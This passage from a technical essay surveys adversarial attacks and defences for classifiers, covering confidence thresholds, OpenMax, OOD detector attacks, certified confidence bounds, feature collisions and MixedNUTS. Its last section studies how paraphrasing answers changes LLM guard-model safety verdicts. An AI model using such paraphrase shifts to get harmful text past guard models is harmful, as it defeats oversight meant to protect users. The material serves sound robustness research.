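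The evaluation used only FGSM and PGD, but the output function is a reason to try other attacks. It applies softmax to cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1. With ten classes, no probability can then exceed about 0.45, so the cross-entropy gradient is spread over the wrong classes, as it would be at a high temperature. An attack on the gap between the correct class's similarity and the largest wrong one would avoid this. Given what happened to the earlier codes' 57%, 14.5% under PGD, the only iterative attack used, is weak evidence that learned codewords improve the decision boundary.

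## Refusing to answer when confidence is low

A classifier that can abstain gives a label only if its confidence reaches a threshold τ. Otherwise it refuses, for example by passing the input to a person. An attacker then needs both a wrong label and a confidence of at least τ, so an output function that lowers confidence can affect security even if it changes no labels.

In the linear model from the discussion of FGSM, the margin is 3 and a shift of about 5/255 per pixel changes the label. If there are two classes and the classifier refuses to answer below a confidence of 0.9, an attacker who wants a wrong answer accepted must make the wrong class's logit lead by log 9, or about 2.2. The margin must then fall by 5.2 instead of 3, which takes a shift of about 8.6/255. Raising the temperature to T = 5 increases the required lead to 11 and the shift to about 23/255, but the classifier then refuses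 the unaltered image too, because its confidence is only 0.65. With two classes, raising the temperature is equivalent to raising the threshold, and a threshold of 0.99998 at T = 1 would accept and refuse the same inputs.

### Counting both kinds of error

A classifier that refuses everything never gives a wrong answer, so an evaluation has to count both good inputs refused and wrong answers accepted. In a hypothetical test, a classifier correctly labels 950 of 1,000 unaltered images. The attacker may submit any version of an image within ε of the original, including the original itself.

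| | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled originals refused | 9 of 950 (0.9%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |
| Images with an accepted version that has a wrong label | 400 | 150 |
| Images with any accepted version | 980 | 900 |
| Robust error with refusal | 40.8% | 16.7% |

The last row divides the second row by the third. This error measure comes from *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019). The higher threshold more than halves this error but refuses about ten times as many good images. Stutz and colleagues choose τ so that the classifier refuses at most 1% of the unaltered images it labels correctly. That limit allows a threshold of 0.6 here but not 0.9. Their measure does not count attacks that make the system refuse a good input, although an attacker might want this, for instance to overwhelm the people who review refused cases.

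### Attacks that aim for confidence

The best argument for conservative outputs is that they can help a classifier decide when to abstain. Wang and Loog found that their softRmax network gave low confidence to the altered digits it misclassified, so a confidence threshold could reject such mistakes.

The shape of softRmax supports refusing to answer when confidence is low. Under softmax with ten classes, any logit that leads all the others by at least 4.4 gets a probability of at least 0.9, however large the lead becomes. Under softRmax, a class gets a probability of at least 0.9 only if the logits lie within about 0.16 of its centre, and the centres are 1.41 apart. An attack that pushes the logits too far past the centre therefore leads to a refusal.

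In the earlier two-class example, an image had a logit margin of 1.2 and the attacker could move the margin by 1.5. Moving inwards brings it to −0.3, where the label is wrong but its confidence is only 0.78, so a threshold of 0.9 rejects the image. The wrong class reaches a confidence of 0.9 only for margins between −0.5 and −2.

But Wang and Loog measured confidence under FGSM, which does not look for a confident mistake. An attacker who faces a threshold can optimise for confidence directly. Against softmax, that means raising a wrong class's logit until its lead over every other logit is large enough. For a threshold τ and a served temperature T, a lead of

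$$\kappa = T\,\log\frac{(K-1)\,\tau}{1-\tau}$$

is always enough, and Carlini and Wagner's attack already has a parameter for requiring it. Against softRmax, the earlier attack on the class centres both changes the label and gets past the threshold, because confidence in a wrong class tends to 1 as the logits approach its centre. In the two-class example, being able to move the margin by 1.7 instead of 1.5 is enough to reach 0.9, and moving it by 2.2 brings the confidence to 1.

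A confidence threshold makes the attacker move the logits further. The extra change needed in the pixels depends on how sensitive the logits are to the input, and the output function does not determine that sensitivity once training is over. A usable threshold also has to accept ordinary images, so the attacker only needs to reach logits that ordinary images of the wrong class already produce.

### OpenMax

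Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, proposed a different output, OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class to a trained network. They average the logits of each class's correctly classified training images. They then fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the 20 largest distances between those images' logits and the class average. For a new input, this distribution converts the distance from class i's average into a probability $w_i$ that the input is an outlier for that class. OpenMax transfers part of the leading classes' logits to the unknown class:

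$$\hat z_i = (1-a_i w_i)\,z_i, \qquad \hat z_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_i a_i w_i z_i.$$

The weight $a_i$ shrinks with a class's rank and is zero outside the top ten. (The formula follows the paper's description in words. The printed algorithm has an exponential in place of $w_i$, which would reverse the effect.) Softmax then converts all K + 1 values into probabilities. Suppose the logits are 5, 2 and 0, and $a_i w_i$ is 0.8 for the first class and zero for the others. The new values are 1, 2 and 0, plus 4 for the unknown class, which gets a probability of 0.83. The second class also now has a higher probability than the first, a change that no temperature could produce.

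OpenMax refuses an input if the unknown class has the highest probability or if no class's probability reaches a threshold. Bendale and Boult tested it on 50,000 ImageNet validation images, 15,000 photographs from 360 other classes, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are meaningless to people but which networks label with high confidence. It handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold.

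"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" leaves adversarial examples out of its experiments because the result would depend on the choice of class pairs. It predicts that OpenMax would reject most attacks between unrelated classes, since an attacker would have to produce plausible scores for the other 999 classes as well as a high score for the target.

Two years later, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) tested this expectation in *Adversarial Robustness*. They took eight photographs and four unrecognisable images and tried to alter each so that it would be classified as each of the other ImageNet classes. Their attack changes an image in up to 500 steps to move its logits towards a target vector. The first target was an extreme vector, with 100 for the desired class and −100 for every other class. The second was the desired class's average logit vector, which OpenMax also uses. The table shows the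 success rates averaged over the images.

| Starting images | Target for the logits | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Extreme vector | 99.9% | 81.2% |
| Photographs | Class average | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Unrecognisable images | Extreme vector | 99.6% | 77.3% |
| Unrecognisable images | Class average | 96.0% | 95.9% |

OpenMax lost its advantage when the attack aimed at the class averages. A class average lies inside the region where OpenMax accepts the class, while the extreme vector lies far outside it, much as the tail lies outside the region where softRmax is confident. The average also gave the attacker plausible scores for the other 999 classes. The changes were hard to see, with a perceptual similarity of about 0.99 for the photographs, where 1 means identical.

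The attack stopped as soon as the target class scored highest, and Rozsa and colleagues did not apply OpenMax's additional confidence threshold. One altered stingray image was classified as a goldfish with only 28.9% confidence, so a threshold might have rejected it. Moving the logits closer to the goldfish average would probably have raised that confidence, but the experiment did not measure how high it could go.

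### Getting unfamiliar images accepted

An attacker can also start from an unfamiliar image. Every label is then wrong, so the attack only has to make the system accept the image. ODIN makes a small change of this kind to every image to separate familiar from unfamiliar ones, but an attacker can make it to unfamiliar images alone. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) found in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* that small changes easily fooled leading detectors into accepting unfamiliar images and rejecting familiar ones.

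Larger networks and better scores did not remove the problem. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) attacked a large vision transformer pretrained on a version of ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, using 128 CIFAR-10 pictures as the unfamiliar images. He tested three scores: the largest softmax probability; the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class after adjusting for how the features vary; and a relative version, which subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole. He also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, by comparing each image with the names of familiar and unfamiliar classes.

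The attack used 30 FGSM steps on the detector's own score. Each figure is the probability that the detector ranks an in-distribution image as more familiar than an out-of-distribution one, so random guessing would give 50%.

| Score | Unaltered | Changes of up to 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 71.8% |
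| CLIP | 94.7% | below 10% |

Three of the four detectors became worse than guessing. Averaging the scores of two networks helped. With the relative distance, the pair kept 78.6%, compared with 69.8% and 68.5% for the separate networks. These results come from one attack without restarts, so a stronger search could lower them further.

The results also depend heavily on the stage at which the attacker can alter the image. The CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels, but Fort enlarged them to 384 by 384 before altering them, which gave the attack 144 times as many values to change. When he altered the small images and then enlarged them, the Mahalanobis score fell only to 93.1% and the relative version to 90.1%. This fits the linear argument that the effect of a worst-case change grows with the number of pixels. An attacker who can submit only small images would find the attack much harder than the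 main results suggest.

### Training against confidence-seeking attacks

Four methods are designed to keep confidence low even when an attacker is looking for a confident answer. All of them use ordinary softmax and instead change the training data or the loss, or add another network.

The first is adversarial confidence enhanced training, or ACET, which Hein and colleagues used in their experiments with rescaled noise. Its loss adds a second term to cross-entropy:

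$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{CE}(x_i,y_i) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_{\|u-Z\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\log p_{\max}(u)\Big].$$

Here Z is a random noise image, and PGD searches for the maximum. Training on noise without this search gave little protection. When Hein and colleagues attacked noise images in the same way at test time, average confidence was 1.00 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 0.985 for a network trained on noise without the search, and 0.112 for the ACET network.

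The benefit did not extend to all unfamiliar inputs. Average confidence on CIFAR-100 images was 0.764 for both the ordinary and the ACET network. On adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 test images, ACET lowered average confidence from 1.00 to 0.63, but a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary test images still accepted 59.0% of the adversarial ones. On house numbers, a similar threshold accepted only 27.9% of them. ACET gives no guarantee, because PGD can miss a nearby input with higher confidence.

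Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, from Stutz and colleagues, applies the idea to familiar images. During training, PGD looks for the change δ within ε that gives some wrong class the highest probability. Ordinary adversarial training would teach the network to give the altered image its correct label with full confidence. Here the target is a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities for all K classes, in which the correct label has weight

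$$\lambda(\delta) = \left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}.$$

With ρ = 10, the value used in the experiments, a change one tenth the size of ε lowers the weight to 0.35. With ten classes, the target probability for the correct class is then 0.41. At half of ε, the target is practically 1/10 for every class. The model may still mislabel the altered images, so the method protects only a system that refuses low-confidence answers.

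The evaluation used seven attacks, most of which maximised confidence, and counted the worst result for each image. Both networks in the table could refuse to answer, with τ set by the 1% rule. The figures are robust errors, so lower is better.

| Images and permitted change | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 (as in training) | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| MNIST, L∞ 0.4 | 100% | 11.9% |
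| SVHN, L∞ 0.03 (as in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN, L2 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.03 (as in training) | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |

Low confidence seems to generalize to unfamiliar kinds of change better than correct labels do. The new method was also more accurate than adversarial training on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Without refusals, its error was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for ordinary training. But against the changes used in training, it did slightly worse than adversarial training on two of the three datasets, and an error of 68.4% is still too high to be secure.

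The true errors may also be higher. On SVHN, the most successful single run of an attack on Stutz and colleagues' network produced an error of 23.6%, while all 84 runs together produced 39.1%. For adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues conclude that their network is harder to break. But the large difference between one run and many also means that individual runs often miss confident mistakes, so further attacks might find more.

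### Certified limits on confidence

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, replaced the search with a calculation that covers every permitted change. Their method, GOOD, uses interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of values each pixel can take and works out a range for every unit, layer by layer. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. At the last layer, this gives an upper bound $u_{kl}$ on each difference $z_k - z_l$, and so a bound on the confidence:

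$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} p_k(x') \le \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-u_{kl}}}, \qquad u_{kk}=0.$$

If there are ten classes and class k's logit can exceed each of the others by at most 1, the probability of class k is at most about 0.23. GOOD trains the network to keep such upper bounds low around images from a large and varied collection. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way was certified to have confidence below 22.7% however the pixel values were changed, provided none changed by more than 0.01 (about 2.6/255).

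The guarantee covers only the image it was calculated for, so the next unfamiliar image may not have a low bound. The ranges also become loose in deep networks because the calculation ignores how units vary together. Bitterwolf and colleagues reported almost no loss of accuracy, but *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) later described GOOD's 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as far below that of the best networks and said that the method did not scale to ImageNet.

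Their replacement, ProoD, moves the certified part into a second network, which gives each input a probability q(x) of being familiar. An unrestricted classifier produces softmax probabilities $s_y(x)$, and the final output combines the two:

$$p_y(x) = q(x)\,s_y(x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K}.$$

Since $s_y$ cannot exceed 1, a certified limit on q also limits the final confidence. If q stays below 0.1 everywhere within ε and there are ten classes, no class can have confidence above 0.19, even if an attacker has complete control over the classifier's probabilities. The formula preserves the order of the classes, so ProoD always predicts the same label as the classifier.

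The second network also gives ProoD the behaviour that Wang and Loog wanted in the tail. All the weights in its last layer are negative and the layer's ReLU inputs are never negative, so the familiarity score can only fall as those inputs grow. When q goes to zero, every class's probability goes to 1/K, although the classifier still uses softmax.

Neither GOOD nor ProoD certifies anything about adversarial examples made from familiar images. Meinke and colleagues left these out because making a model robust on familiar images usually lowers its accuracy. The certificates also cover only changes of at most ε to each pixel, and rotating or shifting an image can change individual pixels by far more. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) reports tests of ten strong detectors against several kinds of change. Both GOOD and ACET were vulnerable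 to affine transformations, which include rotation, shifting and scaling.

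## What no output function can repair

Softmax, softRmax, OpenMax and a confidence threshold all work from the network's logits. If two images have the same logits, each of these functions gives them the same output.

### Equal logits, equal answers

Suppose an attacker changes a photograph of a cat, x, within the limit ε, and the altered image x′ gets exactly the logits of a genuine photograph of a dog, d. Let F be any rule that turns logits into a label or a refusal. Since z(x′) = z(d),

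$$F(z(x')) = F(z(d)).$$

If F labels both images "dog", it mislabels the altered cat, and if it labels both "cat", it mislabels the genuine dog. Any other label is wrong for both images, and a refusal rejects the genuine dog along with the altered cat. The unchanged-label proof for temperature scaling covers only functions that preserve the order of the logits, but this proof assumes nothing about F, so it also covers functions that reorder the classes.

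Choosing the answer at random does not help. A random rule gives both images the same chance of each answer, so its chances of labelling the cat correctly and the dog correctly add up to at most 1. The same holds for a whole test set. If an attacker can match a different altered image to each of 1,000 genuine ones, a rule that labels 95% of the genuine images correctly can label at most 5% of the altered ones correctly.

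An attacker will rarely achieve an exact match. Suppose instead that each logit of x′ is within η of the corresponding logit of d. Under softmax at temperature T, the odds of a class, p/(1 − p), then differ between the two images by at most a factor of $e^{2\eta/T}$. With η = 0.1 and T = 1, if softmax assigns "dog" a confidence of 0.90 for the genuine dog, it assigns "dog" at least 0.88 for the altered cat.

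A rule with a sharp boundary could still separate two images whose logits are nearly equal. To stop the attack in general, it would need a boundary within η of every genuine image that an attacker can match. Such a rule is usable only if genuine images of the same class are less than η apart. Otherwise, the boundaries that reject altered cat images would also reject other genuine dog images.

The argument extends to the last hidden layer. Each logit is a weighted sum of that layer's features plus a constant, $z_i = w_i\cdot h + b_i$, so equal features give equal logits. If the features of two images are a Euclidean distance $r$ apart, their values of logit $i$ differ by at most $\|w_i\|\,r$. Two images with equal features also get the same result from anything else computed from those features, such as a new final layer or a distance to class centres. Images with equal logits, however, can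 have different features. A detector that uses earlier layers or the pixels, as the certified detectors do, may still distinguish images with equal last-layer features.

### Matching the features of another image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed how closely an attacker can match features in practice. They took a source image $x_s$ and an unrelated guide image $x_g$, and searched for

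$$\min_{x'} \|h(x')-h(x_g)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x_s\|_\infty \le \delta.$$

They usually set δ to 10/255, which made the changes barely visible and left no detectable trace of the guide image. Most of their tests used CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier with 154,587 input values and 4,096 features in its last hidden layer. For 100 random pairs of source and guide images, the network gave the altered image the guide's label 95 times and never gave it the source's label, even though the search did not use labels. On other networks, the altered image took the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

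The next table gives the average distance between the altered image's features and the guide's, as a fraction of the distance between the source's features and the guide's. Sabour and colleagues also ran the search on networks with random weights.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Trained network | Random orthogonal weights | Ordinary random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 32% | 34% | 52% |
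| 10/255 | 12% | 12% | 26% |
| 25/255 | 5% | 5% | 4% |

These matches are close but not exact, so the remaining distance has to be compared with the distances between genuine images. Sabour and colleagues found that the altered image was often the guide's nearest neighbour, and that the two were much closer than an image usually is to its nearest neighbour in the same class. In 71% of CaffeNet pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours. A boundary fine enough to separate the altered image from the guide would therefore also separate many genuine images of one class from each other.

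The altered images also passed statistical tests for outliers among the guide's neighbours. Ordinary adversarial examples, made only to change the label, fit in less well. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the features of many such examples end up far from those of their original class, and the great majority end up close to those of the target class. A detector may catch ordinary examples because their features look unusual, but still miss an image whose features an attacker has matched to those of a genuine image.

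The linear explanation of adversarial examples does not account for these matches. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source image, the search never brought the distance below 80% of its starting value. The results with random weights suggest that the network's architecture is partly responsible.

The method was less reliable on small images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it worked for some pairs, but others needed changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. The evidence for near-equal features is therefore strongest for ImageNet-sized photographs, whereas most tests of softRmax and similar functions used small images. Logits may be easier to match than features because a network usually has far fewer logits. On a version of CaffeNet retrained to recognise photographic styles, the search often failed to match the last hidden layer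 but readily produced adversarial images by matching the logits.

Later work supports the general finding. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) says that pairs of images with nearly identical features and drastically different content are straightforward to construct for standard networks. The search for these pairs did not limit how much an image could change, so it confirms that near-collisions exist but does not show that small changes can produce them.

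The OpenMax experiments come closest to a direct test of the limit, because Rozsa and colleagues kept one network's weights fixed and replaced only its softmax. Once the attack targeted the average logits of a class, they found no significant difference between OpenMax and softmax (p = 0.741). They expect averaging the logits of a few correctly classified images to work about as well. If so, an attacker would not need the averages stored in OpenMax.

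### Where the limit does not apply

The proof holds for fixed weights. Training with a different output function changes the features, and may move altered cat images away from genuine dog images. The high-temperature training of Raina and colleagues may have done this to a modest degree, and the proof does not rule out the same effect for softRmax. The proof implies that any such gain must come from the new weights, so a researcher can look for it by attacking the logits or the features directly.

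How much the limit matters also depends on how often collisions occur. If a network correctly labels every image within ε of x, none of those images can have the same logits as an image it correctly places in another class. Robust networks have fewer harmful collisions by definition.

An attacker must also find the collisions. Images that Sabour and colleagues built on one network caused errors on others 54% of the time on average, but those networks usually did not assign the guide's label. An attacker without access to the features or logits may therefore fail to make a close match, and a refusal rule can still stop cruder attacks.

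### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the features by putting an attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(z_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

For each batch of images, PGD searches for changes that raise the loss. The optimiser then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels. If the model gives an altered cat image the logits of a dog, the loss is high, and the update pushes the logits back towards "cat". The output function is still ordinary softmax. The main drawback is that ten PGD steps make each update take roughly eleven times as much computation.

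RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack and accepts lower figures from adaptive attacks. It generally excludes classifiers that use randomness or run an optimisation for each input, because such defences often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. The best entry from 2023 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had 71.07% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.27% on unaltered images. According to a copy of the table in Carlini's *Initial Query*, it was trained with 50 million additional synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record to about 73.7% in 2024, and later networks may have exceeded that.

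The 2023 network mislabels 6.7% of unaltered images, and AutoAttack finds adversarial examples for another 22.2%. A standard network labels 98.5% of unaltered images correctly, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is zero.

### Combining a robust network with an accurate one

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, used an output function to recover some of the accuracy that robust networks lose. Their classifier runs an accurate but fragile network and an adversarially trained one on the same image, then mixes their probabilities:

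$$p_i^{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_i^{\text{acc}} + \alpha\,p_i^{\text{rob}}, \qquad \alpha \ge \tfrac12.$$

They serve the accurate network at the limit T = 0, where its chosen class a gets probability 1 and all others get 0. The robust network can then overrule it in favour of another class k only if

$$p_k^{\text{rob}} - p_a^{\text{rob}} > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

With α = 0.9, the robust network needs a lead of 0.11 to override the accurate network. Suppose that for an unaltered image of a cat, the robust network wrongly gives "dog" 0.40 and "cat" 0.35, while the accurate network correctly predicts "cat". The robust network's lead of 0.05 is too small, so the mixture predicts "cat". Now suppose an attack makes the accurate network predict "dog", but the robust network still gives "cat" 0.60 and "dog" 0.20. Its lead of 0.40 is large enough, so the mixture again predicts "cat". If the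 attack had cut that lead to 0.05, the mixture would have predicted "dog".

The mixture therefore works best if the robust network is confident when it is right, even under attack, and hesitant when it is wrong. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in many robust networks and used a nonlinear function to strengthen it:

$$M(z) = s\,|u|^{p}\,\mathrm{sign}(u), \qquad u = \mathrm{GELU}\big(\mathrm{LN}(z)+c\big).$$

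LN rescales each image's logits to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, moves low values towards zero. Raising the rest to the power p then spreads them apart. With p = 4, the value used for CIFAR-10, 0.5 becomes 0.0625 and 2 becomes 16, whereas a temperature would divide both by the same number.

A search over a small set of images chooses s, c, p and α. On CIFAR-10, the search required 98.5% of the robust network's correct answers under attack to keep a lead too large for the accurate network to overturn. It then minimised the share of the robust network's mistakes on unaltered images that also had such a lead. About 67% of those mistakes still did, so the accurate network could correct at most a third of them.

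| Images | Network | Unaltered | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accurate | 98.50% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Accurate | 91.38% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | Accurate | 86.18% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Robust | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |

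On all three datasets, the mixture is slightly less robust than the robust network alone but more accurate on unaltered images. The gain in accuracy is largest on CIFAR-100, at 7.9 points. Applying the function to the robust CIFAR-10 network alone barely changed accuracy on unaltered images, from 93.27% to 93.25%, and left accuracy on a sample of attacked images at 71.4%. The function matters in the mixture because it determines which network prevails when the two disagree.

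For the mixture, the limit from equal logits applies only when both networks' logits match. An attacker can make the accurate network produce the logits of a dog, but the robust network's logits are much harder to match.

The accurate network's outputs at T = 0 provide no gradient, so gradient masking would have hindered an ordinary attack. Bai and colleagues instead had AutoAttack follow the gradients of a similar mixture, which used the accurate network's ordinary probabilities and mostly the robust network's untransformed logits. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 42.97% when the attack had to go through the full transformation and 41.80% when it could largely bypass it. The black-box Square Attack found 12 vulnerable images that the gradient attacks had missed when going through the full transformation, but no additional ones when they could largely bypass it.

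### Paraphrases and guard models

Many chatbots check their answers with a guard model, a classifier that screens text for harmful content. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested whether paraphrasing an answer changes the guard model's verdict, and compared temperature scaling with further training as a remedy. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

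A model that outputs a single score will inevitably give some different texts the same score. If a polite refusal and a harmful text both score 0.41, no function of the score can accept the refusal and block the harmful text. Separating their scores requires changing the model.

Pinneri and Louizos used a language model to paraphrase answers and to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. They computed a target score for each set of paraphrases and trained the guard model to score every version close to it. Using the mean or the median as the target lowered accuracy on average, apparently because it pushed scores towards "safe". They therefore used a percentile that depends on how skewed the scores are. For example, if a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is near the 25th percentile. The training needed no human labels, while temperature scaling needed labelled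 examples to choose T.

The table gives the expected calibration error, in percent, of six models from three families on BeaverTails, a set of answers with human safety labels. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Guard model | Original | Temperature | Consistency training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 28.7 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 12.0 |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 25.6 | 17.4 | 18.2 | 11.8 |
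| Granite Guardian 2B | 4.7 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 8.7 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 4.5 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.4 | 32.2 | 42.8 | 22.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.4 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 23.7 |

Temperature scaling left all six models with lower calibration error than the training did, though it raised Granite Guardian 2B's error from 4.7% to 5.6%. The training worsened the calibration of both Granite models, which had started out well calibrated. For four of the six original models, the selected temperature was the highest in the search, T = 5, so a wider search might have favoured temperature scaling further.

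To assess stability, Pinneri and Louizos calculated the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase changed the verdict. The training changed these rates. Temperature scaling did not change any of them, because it does not affect which side of 0.5 a score falls on.

| Guard model | Answers rated unsafe: original | After training | Answers rated safe: original | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
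| LLaMA Guard 1B | 79.5% | 36.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 59.1% | 50.0% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% | 46.8% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% | 65.4% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% | 35.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% |

"Unsafe" verdicts became much more stable, but "safe" verdicts became slightly less stable in five of the six models. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by one to three points in five models and fell by 0.1 points in the sixth.

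Pinneri and Louizos also write that temperature scaling can make verdicts more consistent within ranges of confidence. For ShieldGemma 9B, the share of answers with a changed verdict fell from 50% to 3% among those scored between 0.25 and 0.75. They explain in their appendix that such drops occur because answers move between ranges. At T = 5, that middle range includes every answer that originally scored between about 0.004 and 0.996. Most of the added answers have stable verdicts, so the share falls even though temperature scaling changes no verdicts.

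Some of the measured instability probably reflects real differences in meaning between paraphrases. On a standard test of sentence similarity, the model that filtered the paraphrases was right in 64% of the cases where it judged two sentences equivalent, and in 83% of the most confident ones. In one pair from the study, LLaMA Guard 8B scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90. The second sentence allows authorised visitors, so a different score could be reasonable. After training, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44, and both counted as unsafe.
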